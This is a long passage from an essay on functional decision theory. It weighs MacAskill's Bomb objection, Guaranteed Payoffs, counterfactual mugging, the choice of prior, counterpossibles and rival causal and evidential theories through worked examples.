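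One commenter on MacAskill's post objects that people think badly about tiny chances of horrible outcomes. Most would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had one chance in 10^24 of burning them to death, although they take much larger risks every day. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. The fine is far less shocking than the bomb, but an agent who can see it in Left must still lose $1,000 to follow the better policy, when she could lose only $100 by taking Right.

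The problem doesn't need such an extraordinary predictor, either. Someone who values her life at $10 million should accept a risk of death of up to one in 100,000 to save $100. If the predictor errs once in 200,000 cases, FDT still recommends taking Left. Of a million people who would take Left, about five would find a bomb and burn to death, and the rest would save $100 each.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

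MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each of her acts would bring should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory should respect this, because the agent has no uncertainty left for an expected utility calculation to handle.

In Bomb, the agent knows that there is a bomb in Left. Left costs her D and Right costs her $100, so the principle requires Right. FDT uses a different sum:

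EU(Left) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(note) = Left)) × U(o)

As in the transparent Newcomb problem, she doesn't condition P on what she has seen, so she assigns nearly all the probability to outcomes in which Left is empty, even though she can see the bomb there. FDT breaks the principle at this step. A follower of TDT who updates on seeing the bomb, and keeps that fact fixed when she compares outputs, takes Right.

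Some people reply that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill answers that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. This seems right, since an agent who allows a one-in-a-million chance that the bomb is an illusion still expects to lose almost all of D by taking Left. Demski accepts a weaker principle, that an agent should choose the best act if she was certain from the start, but he denies that certainty she acquires later should have the same effect.

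Several commenters point out that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also breaks Guaranteed Payoffs. Once the agent reaches the city, she is certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. Anyone who thinks she should pay has therefore already rejected the principle. But rejecting it doesn't commit anyone to taking Left. Gauthier's later rule, for example, was that an agent should carry out a plan only if she is better off doing so than if she had never adopted it. This separates the cases in which her policy has already helped her from those in which it has not:

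| When she has to act | What her policy has brought her | CDT and EDT | Gauthier's later rule | UDT and updateless FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Her life | Refuses to pay | Pays | Pays |
| Transparent Newcomb, with both boxes full | $1,000,000 | Takes both | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Nothing | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays |
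| Bomb, after reading the note | Nothing | Takes Right | Takes Right | Takes Left |

Followers of Gauthier's rule give up an expected $4,950 in counterfactual mugging, but the rule shows that someone can accept the best-known argument for FDT and still refuse to choose an option that would burn them.

A commenter on MacAskill's post gives an everyday example of a policy that requires accepting a loss when it has brought no benefit. An honest person who wants to keep her secrets has to refuse some questions even when she has nothing to hide, because otherwise people could tell from a refusal that she was hiding something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she has something to hide, and that she would lose 200 if exposed and 10, through suspicion, if she refused to answer. She loses 10 if she always refuses, but an expected 0.1 × 200 = 20 if she refuses only when she has something to hide.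 When she refuses with nothing to hide, she loses 10 for the sake of a situation she isn't in. Many people would approve, but they may be thinking of someone who will face such questions again, and in that case a follower of CDT would also refuse, to protect her reputation for silence.

### Replies to Bomb

#### What the simulated agent saw

MacAskill's story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and one of the commenters noticed that FDT's advice depends on this. The table gives the expected cost of two policies by the prior:

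| | The simulated agent saw a bomb in Left | The simulated agent saw an empty Left box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left whatever it contains | D ÷ 10^24 | D ÷ 10^24 |
| Take Left only if it is empty | About $100 | $100 ÷ 10^24 |

If the simulated agent saw an empty box, she took that box under either policy, so the predictor expected Left. If the real agent then finds a bomb, she knows that the predictor made one of his rare mistakes and that her response to the bomb did not influence him. Under both FDT and CDT, she should take Right. So MacAskill's objection works only if the predictor considered what she would do on seeing the bomb.

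Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by making the boxes transparent and having the predictor forecast what the agent will do if she sees a bomb in Left. Taking Right covers her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. Schmied accepts that FDT still recommends Left in this version, so the ambiguity in the original case doesn't defeat the objection.

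#### Whether she might be the simulation

An agent who sees a bomb may be unable to tell whether she is real or simulated if the simulated agent saw one too. One commenter concludes that she is almost certainly simulated and should take Left, because this will save the real agent $100.

How likely the agent is to be the simulation depends on what she tends to do. The simulated agent always sees a bomb. If she tends to take Left, her real counterpart sees one only once in 10^24 cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. If she tends to take Right, her real counterpart nearly always sees one too, so her chance of being real is about a half, and taking Left would be irrational. The argument therefore gives a reason to take Left only to agents who would take it anyway.

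It also assumes that a simulated agent would care what happens to the real one. Another commenter describes someone who cares only about *herself*, whichever of the two she is. If she is simulated, her choice doesn't matter to her, because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT can't give her this advice, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't mark which person is "me". The commenter considers this a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have such selfish desires, but not for AI systems, whose designers can leave such desires out. Someone replied that even this person would want to bind herself to Left before looking. The commenter answered that she had not done so, and saw no way to show that her choice of Right was irrational.

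#### How agents come to face the bomb

Demski replies by applying his requirement that a decision problem include an account of how agents get into it. If 10^24 agents of each kind face the boxes, everyone who takes Right loses $100, while about one of those who take Left burns and the rest lose nothing. He thinks judging the policy of taking Left by the one who burns is like criticising a sensible bet because it lost. Another commenter compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane foolish for having boarded it.

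These comparisons leave out the feature of Bomb that critics care about, which is that the agent knows where the bomb is and can still avoid it by paying $100. The passengers could not have known about the crash when they boarded, and a gambler who has lost has no further choice to make. Gamblers who could take back a losing bet after seeing the dice would do so.

The commenter who mentions the plane also describes a bet that comes closer. A predictor stakes $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. She can refuse to pay if she loses, but if she wins, he pays only if he predicts that she would have paid after losing. By the prior, a policy of paying her losses earns her an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet. An agent who respects Guaranteed Payoffs will never pay after losing, so she never collects anything. This is a real drawback of the principle, but the bet has the same structure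 as counterfactual mugging, and someone who refuses to pay there will refuse here too.

Demski adds that taking Left is the best *strategy* for the game as a whole, in the ordinary game-theoretic sense. CDT also requires each choice to be the best one from that point on. This describes the disagreement well, and it shows that the case for Left doesn't depend on any exotic account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. But it doesn't show that CDT's extra requirement is wrong. A causal decision theorist can accept Demski's full history of how agents reach the boxes and say that the agent should use it to work out where she is.

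#### Heighn's defences

Heighn, a defender of FDT, has replied to MacAskill and to the blogger omnizoid, who shares MacAskill's objection. Heighn emphasises that Left-takers almost never find a bomb. If equal numbers of Left-takers and Right-takers face the boxes, then among those who see a bomb, Right-takers outnumber Left-takers by about 10^24 to one. This is a good reason to want to be a Left-taker, but it doesn't give someone who has already found a bomb a reason to take Left.

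Heighn also argues that the agent decides twice, first in the predictor's model and then in her own head, and that Guaranteed Payoffs should apply to the first decision, when choosing Left almost guarantees that she can live for free. But in the version that causes trouble for FDT, the modelled agent also sees a bomb. If she believes what she sees, the principle requires her to take Right as well. Left looks free only to someone considering the choice before the predictor has placed the bomb, and the dispute is about whether the agent should still reason from that point of view.

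In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid answers that a theory of what kind of agent to be could recommend self-harm that is certain to bring no benefit, but that an agent who already exists has no reason to harm herself in this way. This answer relies on the distinction between good dispositions and rational acts, which Heighn rejects.

### The exchange of 2026

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated MacAskill's objection and added a case of his own. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes the agent only if he expects her to painfully cut off her leg thirty years later. She has now been awake for thirty years and must decide whether to do it.

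Suppose that being awake is worth 100 to her, staying asleep is worth 0, and losing the leg subtracts 10. Under the prior, being willing to cut it off has an expected value of 0.999 × 90 = 89.91, and being unwilling has an expected value of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so FDT recommends cutting. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this makes no sense, because she is already awake and cutting off her leg can't make that any more likely.

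This case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker more than it resembles Bomb, since the agent is probably awake only because she is willing to lose the leg. But the driver gets $1,000 from the person he rescued, whereas nobody receives anything when the agent loses her leg. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg may be paying out of fairness or gratitude, rather than because the policy is a good one. The case is therefore a cleaner test of FDT than the hitchhiker. It is also awkward for Gauthier's rule, which agrees with FDT here because the agent is better off awake without a leg than asleep.

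Bentham's Bulldog also considers the reply that the agent in such problems might be the simulation. He says we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. Defenders of FDT answer that if she can use this knowledge to choose differently, the simulation no longer reliably predicts her choice. This is a fair answer to the stipulation, but the reply that she might be the simulation doesn't apply to Schmied's version of Bomb, which contains no simulation.

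Schmied's post appeared nine days after the essay. Schmied imagines someone who has made the general commitment the post recommends and then finds the bomb. She cries, reaches for Right, then takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied grants that this remains counterintuitive, and that only experience could show whether a real person would go through with it. Schmied wants to keep FDT's advice without having to call the act rational.

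Philosophers use "resoluteness" to mean carrying out a plan against one's present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent is capable of it. Those arguments help Schmied's agent more than FDT's, because Schmied's agent has actually made a commitment, whereas FDT gives the same advice to someone who had never considered the matter before seeing the bomb. Dai objected to Schmied's proposal because he didn't want to concede that agents should force themselves to be irrational while there was still hope of a better account of rationality, on which they could do what is rational at all times.

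Another reader argued that nobody should be confident enough in any decision theory to take Left. Suppose the agent values her life at $10 million. If FDT is correct, Left is better by about $100, and if CDT is correct, Right is better by about $10 million. If she weights these stakes by her confidence in each theory, she should take Left only if she is more than 99.999% confident in FDT. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to compare stakes across rival theories in this way. If it does, she should hedge by taking Right. The predictor will foresee this and put a bomb in Left, but she will lose only $100.

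### Which prior to judge from

An agent who judges policies by a prior needs to know which prior to use. Often it makes no difference, as in MacAskill's example of the two sandwiches. Suppose the agent originally gave avocado a 70% chance of being her favourite and hummus a 30% chance, and that her favourite is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. By that prior, always choosing avocado is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, while Demski's policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like is worth 10, as it would be on any other prior. What she eats if she discovers that she likes hummus has no effect on what she gets if she likes avocado, so it doesn't matter how probable she thought each case was.

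In counterfactual mugging, what she would do on tails determines what she gets on heads. The weight she gives to heads therefore matters, and so does the weight she gives to other situations in which somebody might respond to her policy. Nesov's readers invented a rival to the mugger, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid. Suppose the agent was equally likely to meet either of them, and she has met the mugger and learned that the coin landed tails. Her best policy depends on how much of this she sets aside:

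| What she sets aside | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| How the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| How the coin landed and whom she met | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |

Paying is better from the last of these standpoints only if her probability of meeting No-mega was below about 33%. One reader thought that No-mega had no bearing on the original problem, since the agent knows that she has met the mugger. But she also knows that the coin landed tails. An advocate of paying has to explain why the agent should set aside the coin's result but not the fact that she met the mugger.

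The further back an agent goes in setting aside what she has learned, the more situations she considers in which someone might reward her policy, and the more of them she can expect to gain in. But she also gives weight to more situations that she knows did not arise, and accepts more losses in the actual one in exchange for gains in those. CDT and EDT set aside nothing the agent has learned, which at least gives a definite answer to how far back she should go, but gives up all these gains.

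Demski's answer is to use the probabilities that define the decision problem. This works for written puzzles, which state the probabilities. The commenter who described the $2 bet similarly says FDT should do well from the "natural" starting point. But real situations don't come with a description that marks one starting point as natural. Even for Nesov's puzzle, readers disagreed about whether No-mega belonged in it.

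A reader of Schmied's post suggested going back to just before the agent first learned that she would face the problem. This works well in XOR blackmail, where it means going back to before the letter arrived, though not necessarily before the termites did. But in counterfactual mugging, the agent learns about the offer and the result of the toss in the same conversation. Just before that conversation, she didn't know that she would meet the mugger rather than No-mega, so the rule takes her back further than its supporters probably want.

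Academic theories of this kind face the same difficulty. Schwarz also groups FDT with Christopher Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory". In Schmied's paraphrase, Meacham's rule is to do what you would have bound yourself to do, and the answer depends on when you imagine binding yourself.

Going back to the beginning would avoid an arbitrary choice but has strange results. Another reader of Schmied's post pointed out that such an agent might have to set aside her evidence about which values are common in the universe, and might then give weight to values she doesn't hold when deciding what to promote. Schmied replied that the agent would also have to set aside her evidence about what kind of universe she lives in, because it makes no sense to forget one and keep the other. She would then depend almost entirely on her initial probabilities, and nobody has shown which ones are correct.

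#### What follows if the prior is bad

An updateless agent isn't always stuck with a bad prior, because her policy can respond to evidence. Suppose she meets one mugger after another and every coin lands tails. By her prior, there was a 1% chance that all the coins were rigged to do this, and otherwise they were all fair. Fair coins would produce k tails in a row with probability 1/2^k, so after k tails she pays the next mugger only if:

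0.99 × (1/2^k) × $4,950 > 0.01 × $100

She pays thirteen times and then stops, having lost $1,300. If her prior probability of a rigged coin were one in a billion, she would pay 36 times. If it were zero, she would never stop paying, however many tails she saw. In a single meeting, she has no run of tails to react to, so she loses $100 if the coin was rigged or the predictor would never have paid.

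In Bomb, a small doubt about the predictor greatly changes the result. Suppose the agent's prior includes a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor was guessing and put a bomb in Left with 50% probability, whatever she would do. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about D ÷ 2,000,000, so it is better than paying $100 only if D is less than $200 million, compared with $10^26 without the doubt. If the chance that he was guessing is one in ten thousand, the limit falls to $2 million, and a follower of UDT who values her life at $10 million takes Right.

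This partly vindicates the commenters who said that anyone who sees the bomb should suspect she has been misinformed about the predictor. It doesn't answer MacAskill, who can stipulate that she has no such doubts. But it means that an updateless agent would burn only if her prior trust in the predictor were higher than almost anyone could justify, in which case seeing the bomb would not make her reconsider.

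In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin tried to let updateless agents update a little, so that commitments made in ignorance don't bind them. Schmied doubts that this works. It is hard to say which facts an agent may take into account. The agent needs to be able to learn that a predictor is unreliable, but if she may also learn that the coin landed tails, she will refuse to pay and lose the $4,950 that was the reason for not updating.

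## Which events depend on a decision

Whatever prior an agent uses, she has to work out what would have happened under the options she turns down. In FDT, she does this by asking what else would be different if her decision function returned a different output. Without a way to determine which events would be different, FDT doesn't recommend anything, and nobody can compare its results with those of CDT or EDT.

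### Supposing the impossible

A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If an agent's decision function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. When the agent considers two-boxing, she supposes that the function returns something it could not return. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

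The agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. Many such functions exist, and she can suppose without contradiction that she uses one of them, but the predictor studied the function she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as though it behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

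Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting their actions and taking that into account. An agent needs only this second, narrower skill to follow FDT, not a general theory of impossible suppositions.

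The comparison with mathematicians helps only while the answer is unknown. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so supposing it false is like supposing that an unseen coin landed heads. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill asks what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. He thinks that either all of mathematics and the laws of nature would be different, or every statement would be true, since anything follows from a contradiction. Neither result helps someone choose between boxes. An agent who has nearly finished deliberating and can see what her function will return is closer to MacAskill's case than to the mathematicians'.

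### The five-and-ten problem

A well-known puzzle shows what can go wrong when an agent relies on ordinary logic for these suppositions. In it, she can take a $5 note or a $10 note. She knows her own program and reasons by searching for proofs in a standard formal system of arithmetic. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". Her program makes her take the five if she finds a proof of S, and the ten otherwise. This rule looks sensible because S seems to imply that the five is better.

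1. Suppose S is provable. She finds the proof and takes the five.
2. S is then true. She gets $5 for the five, and she doesn't take the ten. In formal logic, "if I take the ten, I get $0" counts as true whenever she doesn't take the ten.
3. She can follow steps 1 and 2 herself, so she can prove "if S is provable, S is true".
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that proves "if S is provable, S is true" also proves S.

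So S is provable, and she takes the five. She has made no logical error, and everything she proved is true. But the second half of S is true only because she doesn't take the ten, and she doesn't take it because she proved S.

One repair is to have her first check whether she can prove that she won't take a certain note, and take that note if she can. A proof of S would let her prove that she won't take the ten. She would then take it, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no proof of S. But this repair works only for agents who decide by searching for proofs, and it stops them from ever proving in advance what they will do.

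A follower of FDT doesn't make this mistake if someone gives her the right diagram, because setting the node to "ten" gives her $10 whatever she expects to do. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that updates an agent's probabilities as though a given logical statement were true, but they couldn't see how to define one, so their formula takes the diagram as given. They call working out such diagrams from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". CDT also takes a diagram as given, but Pearl has explained how to find causal structure from data.

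*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to the June 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog, reports his claim that nobody can ever define these suppositions properly. It defends FDT's answers but leaves that claim to people who know the research. The five-and-ten problem rules out only one reading of "if", which Yudkowsky and Soares don't use, so it doesn't establish his claim.

### Treating the predictor as a player

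Another reply to the same essay, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, accepts that FDT may be poorly defined but holds that well-defined variants can do what it was meant to do. It argues that decision theory begins to turn into game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what an agent *would* do in some situation. It offers this as an explanation of why followers of the newer theories can look irrational in the occasional case that goes badly, such as when they refuse to pay a blackmailer.

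Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this can help with counterpossibles. We can treat the driver as a second player who sees the agent's policy with 99% accuracy and then decides whether to give the agent a ride. Anyone could then learn what would follow from a policy of refusing to pay by watching how the driver treats people who would refuse, without supposing that a function returns something it does not.

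This approach works best when the predictor examines the agent and responds. It is less helpful in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the twin reasons in the same way as the agent but doesn't respond to anything. It also assumes that the policy comes first and the driver's move second. A causal decision theorist will say that by the time the hitchhiker is in the city, the driver has moved and only the hitchhiker's move is left.

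*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the institute that published the FDT paper, includes a similar suggestion from a correspondent. He guesses that game theorists would get the right answers once someone specified these problems in enough detail. He thinks the fault lies in how people formalise problems with very good predictors, not in their decision theories, and that FDT shows how to formalise such problems. If he is right, FDT is a method of describing problems for use with standard theory. But one-boxers and two-boxers would still disagree about whether the correct description puts the choice before the forecast.

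### Predictors who know only statistics

MacAskill argues that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor needn't run the agent's algorithm or anything like it. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or by the agent's past choices. She might also have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to resist. FDT would seem to treat these correlations as merely statistical, like the one between smoking and the lesion, and so recommend taking both boxes. Yet one-boxing was the main motivation for the theory.

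Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this and take both boxes. That seems right when the prediction is based on nationality. Suppose there are equal numbers of Scots and English, and that 90% of Scots and 10% of the English take one box. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and leaves it empty for everyone else, so she is right 90% of the time. One-boxers get $900,000 on average and two-boxers get $101,000. But a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, and an English person who takes only one gets nothing. This is Wells's case of the blue-eyed man, with nationality in place of eye colour.

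MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on *how* the predictor makes her forecast. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* attributes many such criticisms to misunderstandings of the problems. But it opens with Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of Newcomb's problem, which doesn't specify how the predictor makes her forecasts, and FDT's advice depends on that. A critic who supposes that she goes by nationality is filling a gap in the description rather than misunderstanding the problem.

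FDT has more difficulty with past behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who would gain $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen gym visits, but who gains $1,000 for each visit she skips. A follower of CDT always skips, because today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones. A follower of FDT sees that next week's decision will be like today's. If there are no relevant differences between them, she assumes she will go next week if she goes today, so she goes.

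If today's choice is linked to next week's, it should also be linked to last week's. A predictor who watched the agent choose between boxes last week would then have seen an output of nearly the same function, so FDT should recommend taking one box. But the agent now has an extra week of memories, so the input isn't quite the same. FDT's recommendation depends on whether that difference is relevant, and the theory doesn't include a way to decide. MacAskill complains that until someone explains this kind of dependence, FDT is less a new theory than "a promissory note". His criticism is fair for most predictions that people make about one another, but too harsh for exact twins and simulations, where almost any explanation would give the same answer.

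Demski's reply also makes FDT less useful in everyday life. If most human predictors rely on accent, dress or reputation, and FDT treats such predictions as mere correlations, its followers will usually do what followers of CDT do.

### Small changes that reverse the verdict

MacAskill's next objection starts with a physical process, like the lesion, that both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process instead works through a person, who sees that it will make someone a one-boxer and puts the money in, FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. There are many cases in between, such as one where the person only half understands what she is doing. Somewhere along this series, a tiny change would switch FDT's advice, which MacAskill finds implausible.

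Any theory that compares expected utilities will sometimes change its advice suddenly, so a sudden change isn't a fault by itself. EDT, for example, switches from taking two boxes to taking one once the predictor is slightly better than chance, which is harmless because the two options are almost equally good near that point. The objection is serious only if the options' expected utilities also jump.

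They needn't jump if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose there is a probability d that the box's contents follow the output of the agent's decision function, and that otherwise they are settled independently of it. One-boxing is then better by:

d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This advantage shrinks steadily as d falls from 1, and reaches zero when d is 0.001. Below that, she should take both boxes. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that dependence can be imperfect.

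This answers the discontinuity objection if d measures how often a rough model of the agent is accurate. It is less clear what d would be for a person who half understands what she is doing. An agent could treat d as her own uncertainty about whether the process models her, but that assumes there is a fact about whether it does.

### Two calculators

MacAskill's third objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then reverses its sign, so the two compute different functions. If the foreigners use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two compute the same function and differ only in notation.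 MacAskill thinks that which function each calculator computes depends on how we interpret it. If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm also depends on interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

The calculators themselves aren't much of a problem for FDT. Subjunctive dependence doesn't require two systems to compute the same function, since the scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's result computes nothing. On either interpretation, the foreign calculator's display depends on the sum of the figures. Likewise, a predictor who writes "two" whenever she foresees one-boxing still fills the box according to what she foresees.

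MacAskill expects this reply but thinks the problem will return, because most accounts of physical computation let us match physical states to steps in a calculation in many ways. With enough freedom, we could match part of the American economy to the agent's decision function. If she supposed that the function returned something else, she would then also have to suppose that the economy was different, even though it has nothing to do with her boxes.

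A natural restriction is to accept only matches that work for new cases. Anyone who has a record of ten coin tosses and ten of an agent's decisions can invent a code that translates one into the other, but the code will be useless for the eleventh toss and decision. A good simulation of the agent keeps working on problems that nobody had thought of when it was written. This restriction would probably exclude the economy and keep the predictor, but a defender of FDT still has to say how simple or how successful a match must be. MacAskill is right that nobody has provided a complete account, but his example doesn't show that every interpretation is as good as every other.

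### An agent who can work out the prediction

Even a perfect account of dependence would not solve a problem that arises as an agent learns more mathematics. In the puzzle "agent simulates predictor", the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a computer program with limited power. It can't run all of the agent's reasoning, but it can work out roughly what sort of reasoner she is. The agent has a much faster computer and a copy of the program.

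She runs the program and learns its prediction, which is now a mathematical fact she knows. Whatever the prediction is, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so she takes both. The program can predict from an outline of this reasoning that an agent who reasons this way takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty and she gets $1,000. A weaker reasoner who can't run the program still treats the prediction as depending on her decision, so she takes one box and gets the million.

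Being updateless about observations doesn't prevent this, because the agent has only calculated and hasn't looked in the box. An agent who follows UDT may revise her probabilities about mathematics as she calculates. The loss is like the one in the numbers game, where a player does worse because she can predict her opponent, but here the agent faces only a program that fills boxes.

The agent may still have reason to believe that the program is reliable, even though she is powerful enough to always do the opposite of what it predicts. She would gain nothing from being unpredictable, and the program may have no difficulty predicting agents who don't try to prove it wrong.

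The usual proposal is that she should decide before she runs the program, while the prediction still seems to her to depend on her decision. If she settles on one box early enough, even a slow predictor can follow her reasoning to that point. If she thinks the program has a probability r of detecting an early decision to one-box and filling the box, and that the box will otherwise be empty, one-boxing is better when r is more than 0.1%.

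She can decide early and still calculate, by adopting a policy such as "work out the answer, then bet on it" wherever nobody responds to her doing so. But she has to choose the policy when she knows very little mathematics, and her first guesses may be poor. If the program fills the box for everyone, running it first would have shown her that she could safely take the extra $1,000. It is also unclear how early she must decide, since at first she may not yet understand the problem.

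She may also have to accept losses for the sake of something that could never have happened. Suppose the stranger in counterfactual mugging uses a remote digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid him $100 had it been odd. Before she works out the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half, so she adopts the policy of paying. She then calculates that it is odd and hands over $100. A coin might have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been even, so she pays for a benefit in an impossible world. Advocates of deciding early have to explain why that world should count, but deciding late means accepting the empty box.

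### Whether causal counterfactuals are in better order

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of CDT imagine impossible things too. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death's prediction is perfect, survival is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs her $1,000. She knows that Death will be wherever she goes, so she should stay and save the $1,000. But if she follows CDT, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she prefers whichever option she expects not to take. Under Joyce's proposal, she settles when she gives herself a 50.05% chance of staying, because the two options then look equally good.

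Suppose someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict it, so tossing it to choose a city gives her a 50% chance of survival. Let q be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. She calculates that she survives with probability 1 − q if she stays and q if she flees. One of these is always at least 50%, so the coin seems to add nothing, and she turns it down. Yet she believes that she will certainly die without it, so the survival chances she uses to compare her choices differ from the ones she believes she would have after making them.

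This is a serious charge, but it doesn't show that the two theories face the same problem. A world in which the agent goes to Aleppo while Death waits in Damascus breaks the rules of the story but doesn't contradict itself, whereas no possible world contains a function with the wrong output. Philosophers have also worked out in detail which possible worlds a causal counterfactual is about. On Lewis's account, if determinism is true, we imagine a world whose past is the same as ours until just before the choice, when a small "miracle", or breach of our laws of nature, makes the agent choose differently.

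Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses a case from Ahmed to show that this account has its own problem. An agent is 95% confident that L is a true, deterministic law of nature. She must assert or deny L, and she gets 1 if what she says is true and 0 otherwise. Surely she should usually assert it. Suppose she would speak truly if she asserted L. Then the past and L together determine that she asserts it. If she denied L with the same past, her denial would violate L, so L would be false and her denial true. Whenever asserting L would succeed, denying it would too, so CDT can't rank asserting L higher, however confident she is.

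A causal decision theorist could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly. Kment responds with another bet on which this version recommends the wrong choice. Dropping counterfactuals and asking directly what each act would cause doesn't help either. Suppose pressing a button today will improve the world, and Mary will press hers this evening if the agent doesn't press first. Of the agent's two options, only pressing would cause the improvement, but the world improves either way, so the agent has no reason to press.

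Kment's own rule holds fixed everything that the decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If the agent is certain that the past and the laws already settle her choice, the rule gives the same values as EDT, and she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If she is certain that they don't, it gives the same values as CDT, and she takes both boxes. Otherwise, the rule gives a weighted average of the EDT and CDT values.

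With Newcomb's prizes, the evidential part easily dominates the average. Suppose the agent gives determinism a probability of 50%, thinks that it would be equally likely to settle her choice either way, and expects the predictor to be right 99% of the time if it does. When she evaluates one-boxing, she sets aside the possibility that two-boxing was settled, which leaves a one-third chance that her choice was settled. The same holds for two-boxing. One-boxing is then better by:

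1/3 × $979,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $325,667

She should take one box as long as she gives determinism a probability above about 0.2%. Few people could put it lower than that, so under this rule even someone who cares about causes will usually take one box.

The rule doesn't use counterpossibles, because it considers only worlds that could be actual. But it makes the rational choice depend on whether physics is deterministic, whereas in FDT it depends on whether something models the agent. The rule also brings back EDT's problems, since under the rule an agent who is certain that her choices are settled should pay in XOR blackmail, as in EDT. Kment's cases show that even CDT's suppositions need repair, though philosophers understand them far better than FDT's.

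### A choice among three principles

In *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT, each theory has a rule for what to suppose about the world when considering an act, and each rule violates a plausible principle:

- If an agent would prefer B to A whichever of several causally independent facts she learned, and would sometimes strictly prefer it, she should prefer B before she learns anything. EDT violates this.
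- If one option forces her to accept some result, and another leaves her able to secure a better one later, she should prefer the second. CDT violates this.
- If A is certain to bring one result and B a better one, both as evidence and as a cause, she should prefer B. FDT violates this.

Given some standard assumptions about preferences, no theory can satisfy all three. The argument against CDT uses a case from the philosopher Jack Spencer. Box 3 always contains $40. If a predictor expects the agent to take Box 3, he puts $50 in each of Boxes 1 and 2. If he expects her to take Box 1 or Box 2, he leaves that box empty and puts $100 in the other. Boxes 1 and 2 always contain $100 between them, so at least one of them has an expected value of at least $50. A follower of CDT therefore takes one of them, and nearly always finds it empty.

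Now suppose she can choose between a room where she gets $5 and a room with the three boxes, and the predictor makes his forecast only after she picks a room. If he is right 99% of the time, she expects about $1 from the boxes, so she takes the $5. A follower of FDT walks into the room with the boxes and takes $40, which she could also have done.

EDT loses in a variant of XOR blackmail. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she has termites, which would cost her $100,000. A reliable predictor sends a letter to everyone who has termites, would pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or both. If she gets the letter and refuses to pay, she must have termites and loses $100,000. If she pays, her chance of having termites is still 50% and her expected loss is $51,000, so a follower of EDT pays. Before any letter arrives, however, the expected loss is $50,000 for an agent who would refuse and $51,000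 for one who would pay.

Critics dislike FDT's violation in Bomb, but *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* holds that it is the least bad of the three. A follower of CDT could resolve in advance to take the $40 and then stick to it, but the same resolve would have her leave the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, so she would break the third principle too.

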